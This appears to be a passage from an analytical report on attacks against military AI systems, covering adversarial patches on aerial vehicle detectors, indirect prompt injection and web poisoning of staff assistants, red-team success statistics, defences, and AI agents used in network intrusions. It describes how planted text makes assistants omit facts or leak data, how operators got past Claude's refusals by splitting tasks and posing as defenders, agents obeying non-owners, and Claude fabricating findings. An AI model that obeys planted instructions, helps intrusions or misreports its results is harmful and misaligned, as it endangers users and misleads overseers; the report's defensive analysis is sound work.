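Distance is a bigger obstacle. In the main set-up, each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre decal spans about 36 pixels. The decal's design is 256 dots wide, so each pixel blends about seven dots in each direction, and finer detail is lost before the image reaches the model.

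### Tests against aerial detectors

With the camera pointing almost straight down, the decal by Shrestha and colleagues succeeded against one segmentation model in 69% of pictures taken from 19 to 30 metres up. Its success rate fell to 18% at 30 to 40 metres and 4% above 50 metres. Across all heights, the rate fell from 29% when the camera pointed almost straight down to zero when it pointed more than 60 degrees away from vertical. The time of day mattered less. The test used only three vehicles, so the exact figures could change with more vehicles.

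The four detectors were much harder to fool. For comparison, the researchers put an ordinary design of the same size on the same roofs. The optimised decal hid at most 2.6 percentage points more vehicles than the ordinary one. Simply having an object on the roof accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the apparent successes, so a raw success rate can greatly overstate a patch's effectiveness.

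The team also stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to about 21 to 49 metres. None of the 21 attacks in this range worked, but with so few tries, the result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 13.3%. The test used RetinaNet, a detector that the decal had barely affected in simulation, so it doesn't show that printing caused the failures.

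Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report more success with full-size cars. They assumed full knowledge of YOLOv3, a 2018 detector they had retrained on overhead pictures of cars. One patch was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof, and another was a set of 3.2-metre strips on the ground around the car. In digital tests, the detector's accuracy score fell from 56% to 6% with the sheet and 7% with the strips. A random pattern on the roof lowered it to 20%.

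For the physical test, cameras filmed three cars from about 40 metres up in a building and from a drone at about 60 metres. With the roof sheet, the detector's average confidence fell to 20–34% of its normal level in the building footage and 21–75% in the drone footage. The strips worked less well outdoors, where confidence stayed at 43% of normal in one test and 75% in another. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips' effect depends on their exact position around the car, while a sheet on the roof moves with the car.

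These averages don't show how often the detector missed a car. If it normally gave a car a confidence of 0.9, a fall to 34% of that would leave about 0.31, below a typical detection threshold of 0.5. A fall to 75% would leave about 0.67, still above the threshold. The physical results also include no random pattern for comparison. Their caption cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so some of the measurements may be older than the paper.

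Other recent attacks cover more than a roof. *VFACamou* (2026) presents clothing patterns meant to hide people from drones. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a test in which camouflage projected onto scale-model vehicles clearly lowered a detector's confidence. This is only weak evidence about real vehicles, because projecting onto a small model avoids most of the difficulties of weather, dirt and distance.

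### RAND's case against hiding objects this way

The RAND researchers doubted that such attacks would be very useful in war. They imagined a US force using cameras, radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable enemy asset, and asked how the enemy could hide it from the models that process each kind of data.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of patches filmed by a real camera. The team designed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors, and in computer tests the attacks cut detection almost to zero. The team then attached patches to a Jeep, laid others along its route, and drove it round a property in the Californian desert while a drone filmed it. The drone recorded 22 videos, mostly from about 120 metres.

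In the desert, the patches could make a detector identify the Jeep as two separate objects from about 30 metres up. Above that height they stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Hartnett and colleagues call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective", a stronger judgement than the one in the RAND report on the same experiment.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the problem of scale would be worse in war, when an aircraft may watch from many kilometres away. The enemy might need a pattern the size of a football field, which could only protect something that rarely moves. The enemy also can't control the camera's angle or zoom, so a defender could counter the pattern by running several detectors, each trained for a different scale. Ordinary camouflage avoids these difficulties and also hides things from people.

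In a simulation, the researchers added small metal reflectors to vehicles in radar images, and a detector's accuracy score fell from 57% to 32%. The score recovered to 56% after they retrained the detector on images with reflectors. Reflectors also make bright spots that could attract an analyst's attention, so the researchers considered them a poor way to hide.

The audio test is the best evidence that crude methods can reduce a model's accuracy more than calculated attacks. A program that identified speakers in Mandarin recordings was right 82% of the time. A calculated attack, too subtle for a listener to notice, reduced its accuracy to 70%. Adding static reduced it to 56%, and slightly lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. But the calculated attack was designed to fool transcription software, not software that identifies speakers, so the comparison favours the crude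 methods.

The study has other limits. It covers hiding but not decoys, which might need less precision because any false alarm wastes the defender's time. The detectors had no category for a Jeep, and two of the three were trained on urban scenes instead of desert ones. Some of the evaluation was qualitative, and the claim that ordinary concealment is often cheaper is based more on judgement than on prices.

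Later work partly supports RAND's conclusion. The weak results of Shrestha and colleagues against detectors fit it, as does the steep fall in success with height. But Woo and Lee's results at 40 and 60 metres suggest that 30 metres is not a general limit. The number of pixels across the patch matters more than the height, so a camera with a longer lens or a sharper sensor would also let a patch work from further away.

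RAND's claim that vehicles can't include such patterns in their camouflage paint now looks weaker. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) describes a pattern for a whole car that was printed and stuck to a full-size Audi. RAND's conclusion probably still holds for aircraft watching from far away with ordinary cameras, but it is less certain for small drones that fly within a few dozen metres of their targets.

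### How much protection thirty frames give

Zhang and colleagues also argue that video makes the attacker's task harder. Even if a patch hid a vehicle in 99% of frames, a detector processing 30 frames a second would find it about once every 3.3 seconds. If a patch instead hid a tank in 90% of frames, and each frame were independent, the tank would have about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of staying hidden through one second of video.

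The RAND report acknowledges in a note that it assumes errors are independent from frame to frame, but successive frames resemble each other. In the extreme case, the patch works for the whole second on nine passes out of ten and fails for the whole second on the tenth. It still hides the tank in 90% of frames, but the chance that the tank stays hidden for the full second rises from 4% to 90%. If the 30 frames are equivalent to three independent looks, the chance is 0.9^3, or about 73%.

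Waiting for different weather may not help. In the simulations for *ALLUDE* (2026), a single vehicle pattern reduced a detector's accuracy score to zero in all nine weather conditions. However, the camera followed the same frontal path each time, and some older patterns lost their effect when the weather or viewpoint changed. These findings and the results on height and angle suggest that a few frames from different directions are more useful than a long video from a hovering drone.

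The calculation also assumes that one detection is enough. To avoid false alarms, engineers might program the drone to report a tank only after detecting it in at least three of 30 frames. Even if the frames are independent, a patch with a 90% chance of hiding the tank in each frame would then prevent a report about 41% of the time.

### What a second sensor adds

A radar doesn't respond to the colours of a printed patch. Suppose the patch hides a tank from a camera on 90% of passes, the radar misses the tank on 20%, and a detection by either sensor triggers a report. If the failures are independent, the tank escapes detection on 18% of passes (0.9 × 0.2). Even if the failures are correlated, it escapes on at most 20%, because the radar has to miss it too.

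If the system instead reported only what both sensors detect, the tank would escape on 92% of passes with the same independent failures, slightly more than with the camera alone. Engineers might choose this rule to reduce false alarms, but it lets an attacker succeed by fooling either sensor.

RAND recommends combining sensors but did not test a combined system against an attack. It draws on a 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times and discarded the record of their movement each time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a simple majority vote between sensors may fail, and that a system should keep tracking an object even when its label changes.

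Adding cameras gives less protection, since they all see the same paint. The pattern on the Audi was meant to fool a system that combines several camera views. A radar adds weight and cost, which matters on a small drone, and attackers can target it too. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) reports that researchers have already misled systems that combine several kinds of sensor.

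### Why the best attack depends on the whole system

An attacker usually causes a wrong label in order to make the system do something. Choi and colleagues represent a machine as a set of states with rules for moving between them. A self-driving car may be keeping its lane, slowing down, passing, parking or stopped, and it may rely on different models in each state. The attacker chooses a state they want the car to reach, such as stopped.

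In each state, the attacker tries to make the car take a particular action and succeeds with probability α. Otherwise the car behaves as usual. The chance of moving to a state s′ is therefore:

α × (1 if the chosen action leads to s′, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (the normal chance of moving to s′)

Standard methods can then find an *attack policy*, which gives the best action to try in each state. The best action now can depend on how vulnerable the car will be later. One small false obstacle may be enough to stop a car that tends to brake for obstacles, but the attacker may need to create a false blockage across several lanes to stop one that tends to drive round them.

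The same reasoning applies to the invented drone. Suppose it searches from 60 metres, descends to 25 metres to inspect anything suspicious, and reports only what it confirms there. Patch A fools the detector on 20% of passes at 60 metres and on 10% at 25 metres. Patch B has a coarser effect at a distance, fooling it on only 4% of passes at 60 metres, but on 70% at 25 metres. Treating the two stages as independent gives:

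- Patch A prevents a report with probability 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 28%.
- Patch B prevents a report with probability 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.70 = 71%.

If the drone reported from 60 metres without descending, patch A would work better for the attacker, at 20% against 4%. Engineers who tested only the search stage would therefore dismiss the patch that is more dangerous to the complete system. If they tested the complete system, they might discover that a seemingly harmless rule, such as descending for a closer look, helps the attacker.

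Choi and colleagues describe their paper as work in progress, and they did not attack a real system. They assume the attacker knows all the states and the chance of success in each, which an enemy would struggle to learn about a military drone. They also assume a failed attack leaves the system's behaviour unchanged, although in practice it could cause a third action that neither side expected.

### Is it easier to attack the software?

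An attacker who gets into the network may not need to fool the camera. Smith and Ingram, researchers at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) that attacking the computers and software around a model is often more practical than calculating deceptive inputs. An attacker with access could slow the model down, fill the officer's map with false detections or change the model's weights. Smith and Ingram also see a risk when engineers compress a model to fit on a small device, because researchers have built models whose harmful behaviour appears only after compression.

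The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, identifies access through computer networks as the most likely route to an AI system. RAND left attacks on digital images out of its study partly because an enemy inside the network could do more destructive things than alter pixels.

But Smith and Ingram support the comparison with earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues rather than a new test. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), that team could not identify any real attacker who calculated gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about programs that detect network intruders, against which simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical.

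This is reasonable evidence about criminals, who can usually steal a password more easily than they can design a deceptive input. It is weaker evidence about armies, which have laboratories and a strong reason to hide vehicles. A successful hiding attack also leaves no detection to investigate, so nobody may ever learn that it happened.

The claim also depends on the attacker having network access, which is often hard to get. An enemy tank crew may have no way into the drone's network, but they can still paint their tank. If they do get in, altering one model file could affect every drone that uses it, at any height and from any angle, while paint protects only the vehicle it is on.

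Smith and Ingram are therefore probably right about servers that an attacker can reach, such as those behind the command system. For a drone over enemy territory, the camera is easier to reach, but the enemy can't count on an adversarial patch working.

### Training against attacks and proving that they fail

In adversarial training, which teaches a model with attacked pictures, developers look for weights that minimise the average of the worst error an attacker could cause:

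minimise, over the weights, the average of [the maximum of L(f(x + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described earlier, so developers have to run an attack on every picture at every training step. If each attack takes ten gradient calculations, training needs roughly eleven times as much computing. The National Academies committee found that researchers don't understand the trade-off between resisting attacks and accuracy on ordinary pictures, even on standard test collections, and recommended that the Air Force fund research on this trade-off under operational conditions.

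The training also protects mainly against the kinds of attack the developers included. A detector trained to withstand faint changes to every pixel may still fail on an image with a bright patch on a roof. RAND's radar detector recovered almost fully after retraining, but its developers knew exactly what the reflectors looked like.

A defence can also seem effective because it hides the gradient from the attacker without removing the weakness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) described attacks that got round seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. A tester therefore has to design new attacks for each defence, not just repeat the ones it already stops.

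*Certified robustness* avoids this contest by proving that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer for a particular picture. One method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of the picture with random noise added and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, developers can calculate how much an attacker could change the original without affecting the result. The proof holds with very high probability, but the noise makes the classifier less accurate, and each picture may need thousands of runs.

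Other methods protect against patches. Suppose a program cuts a picture of a tank, 130 pixels wide, into 13 equal vertical strips, classifies each strip separately and takes the most common label. A patch 36 pixels wide can touch at most five strips. If 12 strips are classified as "tank" and one as "lorry", the patch can at most reduce the majority to seven against six, so the result is still "tank". If the original split is 11 to two, the patch could leave six strips for "tank" and seven for "lorry", so the method can't prove that the result would survive the patch.

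So the program can certify its answer only when at least 12 of the 13 strips agree, even though each strip shows only a narrow part of the tank. It also needs 13 classifications instead of one, and a larger patch would invalidate the guarantee. The method works better for a large object with a small patch than for a distant tank, where a patch could cover most of the roof. Even a valid certificate guarantees only that the patch can't change the answer, which may be wrong even without a patch.

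## How can hostile text steer the language models that staffs use?

An enemy may be able to change what a language model does by getting it to read a sentence. The enemy needs no access to the model or its network, and sometimes no more technical skill than it takes to write an e-mail.

When a staff officer asks the assistant in the invented command system to summarise a report, the software joins the developer's standing instructions, the officer's request and the report into one text. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes what the model receives as "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens". The model then predicts, token by token, what should come next.

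Indirect prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model processes an officer's request and the report it concerns together, so a sentence in the report that looks enough like an order can change the output. Developers add markers to show where each part begins, and they train the model to give the report less authority than the officer. But the model has only learned from examples to respect the markers, and nothing forces it to. Older software can enforce the separation. For example, a database can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so it treats the name as data even if the name contains a command.

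The model can't ignore every instruction in a document, because officers often want help with texts such as operations orders, which consist almost entirely of instructions. It has to determine which instructions to report, act on or disregard, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

### One planted sentence

Suppose an enemy radio operator suspects that someone is listening and reads out a false supply report, with an instruction for any automated reader to leave the northern bridge out of its summaries. The army intercepts the call, software transcribes and translates it, and the transcript goes into the assistant's document store.

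The store splits each document into passages. A second model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The next morning the officer asks about enemy movements near the river. The software turns the question into a list of numbers too, finds the five passages with the most similar lists, and gives them to the language model along with the question. This method, *retrieval-augmented generation*, lets a model answer from documents that were not in its training data. One of the five passages contains the planted sentence. If the model follows it, the summary omits a tank column that two other reports placed at the bridge.

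Suppose the software retrieves the planted passage for 30% of questions about the river, and the model follows it in 2% of those cases. About 0.6% of questions about the river would then get a wrong answer. But the passage stays in the store, so every new question could produce another wrong answer. If the outcomes were independent, the probability of at least one wrong answer in 100 questions would be about 45%. The enemy could raise that probability by filling the false report with subjects that officers are likely to ask about.

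Military conditions make some of this harder, because the enemy can't see the officer's question, the other passages or the summary. Transcription and translation may garble the sentence, and a linguist who reads the transcript may notice it. A file on a captured laptop would avoid the garbling. The enemy can also practise, because the Pentagon gets many of its models from companies that sell similar ones to the public.

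### What the assistant is allowed to do

If the assistant can only read documents and show text to the officer, the worst result is a wrong summary. That could still get people killed, but the officer may notice that the map shows tanks that the summary omits.

Hostile text can make an assistant leak private data if the assistant can also send messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an e-mail with hidden text that asks for the last month's internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads the hidden text and forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because they can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user.

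An assistant with permission to change records can do damage that outlasts the conversation. In one test scenario in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a planted e-mail makes an assistant mark a warning about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. A military assistant might do the same to a request for ammunition. Some agents also keep notes for later use, and a false note would remain even if the web page it came from were deleted. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes work by the security firm Forcepoint on hidden web text that an agent stores as a fact and trusts weeks later in an unrelated task.

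An assistant often has the same permissions as its user, so a general's assistant is a more valuable target than a clerk's. This difference would have disappeared in the early NGC2 prototype, where any user could open all the data. An assistant may also take orders from the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos* presents eleven case studies from a red-team exercise in which some agents complied with people who were not their owners, which led to unintended access.

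### The Pentagon's classification pilot

The Pentagon will test AI on work where a mistake could directly expose secrets. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial, to begin within six months, of AI tools for deciding how highly to classify information. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the trial will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), which the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have historically made.

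Nobody has publicly reported an attack on ACME. The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which models it would use, and its protections against hostile text are not public either.

Suppose a later version reads draft reports and proposes a label for each. A dishonest contractor could hide a sentence in a draft to make the model propose too low a label, and people without the right clearance could then open the report. Too high a label would keep the report from an ally who needed it. A wrong entry in the central reference could do more harm than a wrong label, because staff across the department would rely on that entry for their own documents.

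The existing process is also poor. An Air Force notice in August described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce such errors, but that an AI system might also misclassify information faster. Hostile text could make errors more targeted than officials' mistakes, which are partly scattered, because an attacker could copy one effective sentence into many documents of their choice.

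### Attacks outside the laboratory

The best-known case in an office assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in the widely used Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a user's e-mail and files. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes how an attacker could have used the flaw to steal data without the victim doing anything. Researchers discovered EchoLeak in 2025 and Microsoft fixed it. No theft is known to have resulted from it.

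Criminals have since begun to plant hostile text themselves. In July 2026 the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In October another firm, Barracuda, found phishing e-mails with hidden instructions for AI assistants, meant to manipulate both the recipient and the assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for these attacks. This is good evidence that criminals think the method is worth trying, but weaker evidence of how often it works.

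### False content on the open web

An attacker can also mislead an assistant with false information alone. If an officer's assistant searches the web, a false article about a bridge collapse could affect its answer within hours. Training the model to ignore planted instructions doesn't help, because the article contains none.

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, discusses the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that placed manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia. Developers may later collect that content as training data, or an assistant may retrieve it directly, and the user may never see the original page.

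Repetition makes the problem worse. If 40 websites carry versions of the same false story, all five retrieved passages may come from them, and the answer will look well supported. Hershkovitz adds that human analysts rely on many of the same sources, so an officer who checks the answer against Wikipedia may find the same error there. An assistant that shows where and when each passage first appeared would help the officer see that the passages share an origin.

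A published falsehood can mislead a staff only if someone there asks about that subject and believes the answer. An assistant on an isolated network can't search the live web, but its document store may hold reports that analysts wrote from web pages.

### How often the attacks work

Dziemian and colleagues describe a three-week public competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models in simulated office, coding and computer-use tasks. Each attempt put the participant's text into one place that an attacker might control, such as an e-mail or a code comment. An attempt succeeded if the model took a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, also gave the user a final answer that concealed it.

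Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

These figures would be higher if the attacks had not also needed to stay concealed. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in roughly 2%, but the agent's answer often revealed the attack. An enemy who wanted an assistant to send out a file might not care if the officer found out a minute later.

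The participants also had advantages that a real attacker usually lacks. They could read the conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. But an attacker may not need to know much about the target, because one family of attacks, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models with only minor changes.

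An attacker who doesn't know which model an army uses could practise on the most resistant one available. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time when researchers reused them on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Alibaba's weaker Qwen model never worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

Newer models do better on some tests. Gray Swan later selected 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic reports that when these attacks were tried against Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The 15-attempt figure was 9.2% for the strongest rival model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most others. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still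 fail against new ones.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, gives a higher average. It covers 40 tasks and 19 models, including older ones such as Claude 3 Haiku. Without added defences, 19.6% of attacks succeeded according to a language-model judge, and 15.4% according to a simpler automatic check. The competition's lower rate includes every rough draft participants tried, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

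A more capable model is not necessarily safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link, possibly due to chance, between models' scores on a hard science test and their resistance to attack. An army that chooses a model for its general ability therefore has to test its resistance separately.

### A hundred tries at 1% each

An attacker who can send a hundred e-mails doesn't need any single one to be likely to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

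1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A defence that cuts the success rate to 0.1% lowers the probability for 100 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts raises it back to about 63%.

The formula usually overstates the danger because real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% after eight tries. In the test it took 200 tries to reach 78.6%, probably because some tasks were easy to attack and others very hard. With safeguards on, the chance after 200 tries was 57.1%.

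The competition is less reassuring, because successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Detection can stop an attacker from succeeding simply by trying many times. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working, a 5% chance of alerting someone who then blocks the attacker, and otherwise does nothing. Even with unlimited e-mails, the attacker would have only about a one in six chance of succeeding before being blocked. Staff therefore need to investigate failed attacks, which are easy to ignore because they did no harm. But the army won't see the attempts an enemy makes at home against a public copy of the model.

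### Training and filtering

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's rules come first, then the user's requests, while text from documents and websites has no authority of its own. Training includes many examples of documents that contain instructions, and it rewards the model for continuing with the user's task.

This works much better against a hostile user than against a hostile document. Cross reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks on this ranking but only 97.13% of indirect ones. The difference may partly reflect harder tests. The indirect figure matters more for a staff assistant that reads other people's documents all day.

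In 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier said there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Attacks now succeed very rarely on some tests, but Schneier's point still holds if "secure" means that a defender can rule out a successful attack.

Filters add a separate check. Anthropic uses one filter to inspect what a tool returns, such as a web page, before the model acts on it. In some products, another filter blocks dangerous actions before they run. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with and without these filters. In the coding and computer-use tests, Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. In the browser test, each scenario had ten attempts, using attacks first developed against an older model.

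| Test | Successful attempts, no filter | Scenarios broken, no filter | Successful attempts, filtered | Scenarios broken, filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Using a computer's screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing, with dangerous actions also blocked | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

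Against the stronger coding attacker, the filter stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but it protected only two more scenarios. With 200 tries, the attacker nearly always found an attempt that got past the filter. Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong because it trained on the test scenarios.

The high coding rates also arise because another filter passes requests that may involve hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. All the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the requests it kept may have been easier to handle. But a military buyer should ask which other models may answer and test those too.

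A filter for military documents would also have to distinguish a planted order from the thousands of real orders, checklists and requests that a headquarters handles. If it blocked too many real ones, staff would look for a way round it.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, argues that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component. Ordinary software around the model should enforce the rules, so that they hold even when it follows a planted instruction. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that stop untrusted text from deciding what an agent does next.

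In the invented command system, one model, shown only the officer's request, could write a plan to find the reports on the river, summarise them and show the result. A second model, with no tools, would read the reports and return a summary. Ordinary code would carry out the plan, which has no step for sending messages, and a sentence in a report couldn't add one.

The officer might still get a false summary, because the second model reads the planted sentence. The design also doesn't suit open-ended requests such as "carry out this order from brigade", where the document has to determine the next steps. Engineers would have to limit the system to a fixed list of actions for such requests, or leave them to a person.

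Simpler limits also help. An assistant that summarises intercepted reports doesn't need to read personnel files or send e-mail outside the headquarters. Engineers can also store captured documents separately from the army's own orders, and block an assistant from sending or changing anything once it has opened a captured document. These limits make the assistant somewhat less convenient to use, but unlike training and filters, they don't depend on recognising the attack.

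### Asking a person first

A person can approve each action before the assistant takes it. This is most useful for rare and serious steps, such as releasing a file to another country or changing a supply order. An officer who gets 200 approval requests a day will probably start to agree without reading them.

The officer also has to see the action itself. In the successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected, the agent's final answer usually gave no sign of what it had done, and they consider the full logs too long and complex for most users to inspect. An approval screen should therefore take the recipient, file name and exact change directly from the software, not from the model's description.

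People could not check every classification decision. Reading the 140-million-page backlog at one page a minute would take one person about 1,200 years of full-time work. ACME's operators could instead require a person to approve every proposal to lower a label and let the system raise labels by itself. That would make it harder for attackers to leak secrets with a planted sentence, but they could still use one to hide useful information behind a higher label, and the over-classification that the Pentagon wants to reduce might get worse.

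## How do attackers use AI to scout and enter networks?

Several of the attacks on the invented drone begin with an ordinary break-in. An enemy who wants to change training labels or swap a model file first has to get into the computers of the contractor, the labelling firm or the army. Attackers now use AI agents for much of this work.

An intrusion usually starts with reconnaissance. The attacker then enters the network, perhaps with a password stolen by a tampered package or through a flaw in an internet-facing server. The first computer seldom holds anything valuable, so the attacker moves through the network, collecting more passwords and looking for machines that do. Then the attacker copies data out or changes it.

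An attacker targeting the drone might begin by finding out who labels the pictures. The answer may be scattered across contract notices, company websites and the online profiles of staff. If the labelling firm advertises for a programmer who knows a particular library, the attacker also learns which package might be worth poisoning. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a regular report on how attackers use AI, describes a real attacker who tried to find out the exact make and model of a valuable target's computer. The attacker asked a language model to look for photographs of that person using it.

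### What agents add to older tools

Long before language models, attackers had programs that could check thousands of internet addresses, note which software answered and match its version against a list of known flaws. Other programs guessed passwords or ran ready-made *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw. But these tools followed fixed rules, so someone still had to read the output, decide which of several hundred findings to pursue, and write the code that passed results from one tool to the next. The number of people who could do this limited how many networks a group could work on at once.

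An AI agent can take over the reading, choosing and coding. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes how Cairn, a free framework for testing network security, does this in a loop. The model reviews the facts it has confirmed, picks one action and carries it out, and the framework records the result as a new fact. The loop ends when the model decides that it has reached the goal, when it runs out of options, or when the operator stops it.

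Suppose a scan of the labelling firm finds a login page, a file server and a forgotten test site. A scanner would only list them, but an AI agent could read the test site's error messages, find a reference to the file server, and examine that server next. Meanwhile, the operator could start a second agent on the firm that supplies the army's maps.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed account of a campaign run this way. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over the next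 ten days it banned the accounts it found and warned affected organisations.

The human operators chose the targets. Their software split each attack into small jobs and gave these to separate copies of Claude, so that each job looked like routine technical work. The operators also claimed to work for security companies and to be running defensive tests. This got round Claude's training to refuse harmful requests for long enough to start the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually led to the group's detection.

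Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in mainly to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack and the use of stolen passwords on other machines, and to decide which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a network, finding a flaw, and writing and testing an exploit, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, while a person was involved for five to twenty minutes.

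An operator who needs ten minutes for every four hours of the agent's work could in principle supervise 24 intrusions at once. In practice, several agents would sometimes need approval at the same time, and the operator would have to remember which target was which. Claude helped the operator keep track by documenting each intrusion as it went, which also allowed another person to take over. Anthropic thinks the group passed some of its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

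Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything, which used up some of the time Claude had saved them. These errors may partly explain why so few of the 30 attacks succeeded, although good defences would explain it too.

Some security researchers publicly doubted the report when it appeared, partly because it lists none of the server addresses or file hashes that other companies could look for in their own logs. It doesn't name the victims either. The 80 to 90% figure is particularly hard to check. Anthropic based it only on the use of Claude it could see, such as the speed and number of requests. It could not observe the people who built the attack software or studied the targets beforehand, so the AI's share of the whole operation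 was probably lower.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it argues in the same report that Claude's abilities make it crucial for defence. But the company gained nothing obvious by admitting that its product had broken into government agencies and invented some of the results. Its main claim, that an agent did most of the hands-on work, is easier to believe now that other companies have found similar campaigns.

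The group mostly used free, standard security tools and wrote little malware. Most of its own programming connected those tools to Claude. Other groups could therefore copy the method without developing new ways to attack a network, and a year later some were using a framework that anyone could download.

### State groups and the defence industry

Foreign intelligence services were interested in defence suppliers well before AI agents existed. According to a Google analysis cited in *Google Warns Chinese and Russian Hackers Are Targeting US Defense Companies* (Phillips, 2026), groups linked to China were the most active threat to the US defence industry by volume. SecurityWeek reports that one Chinese group, UNC6508, targeted academic, medical and military research institutions in North America for years.

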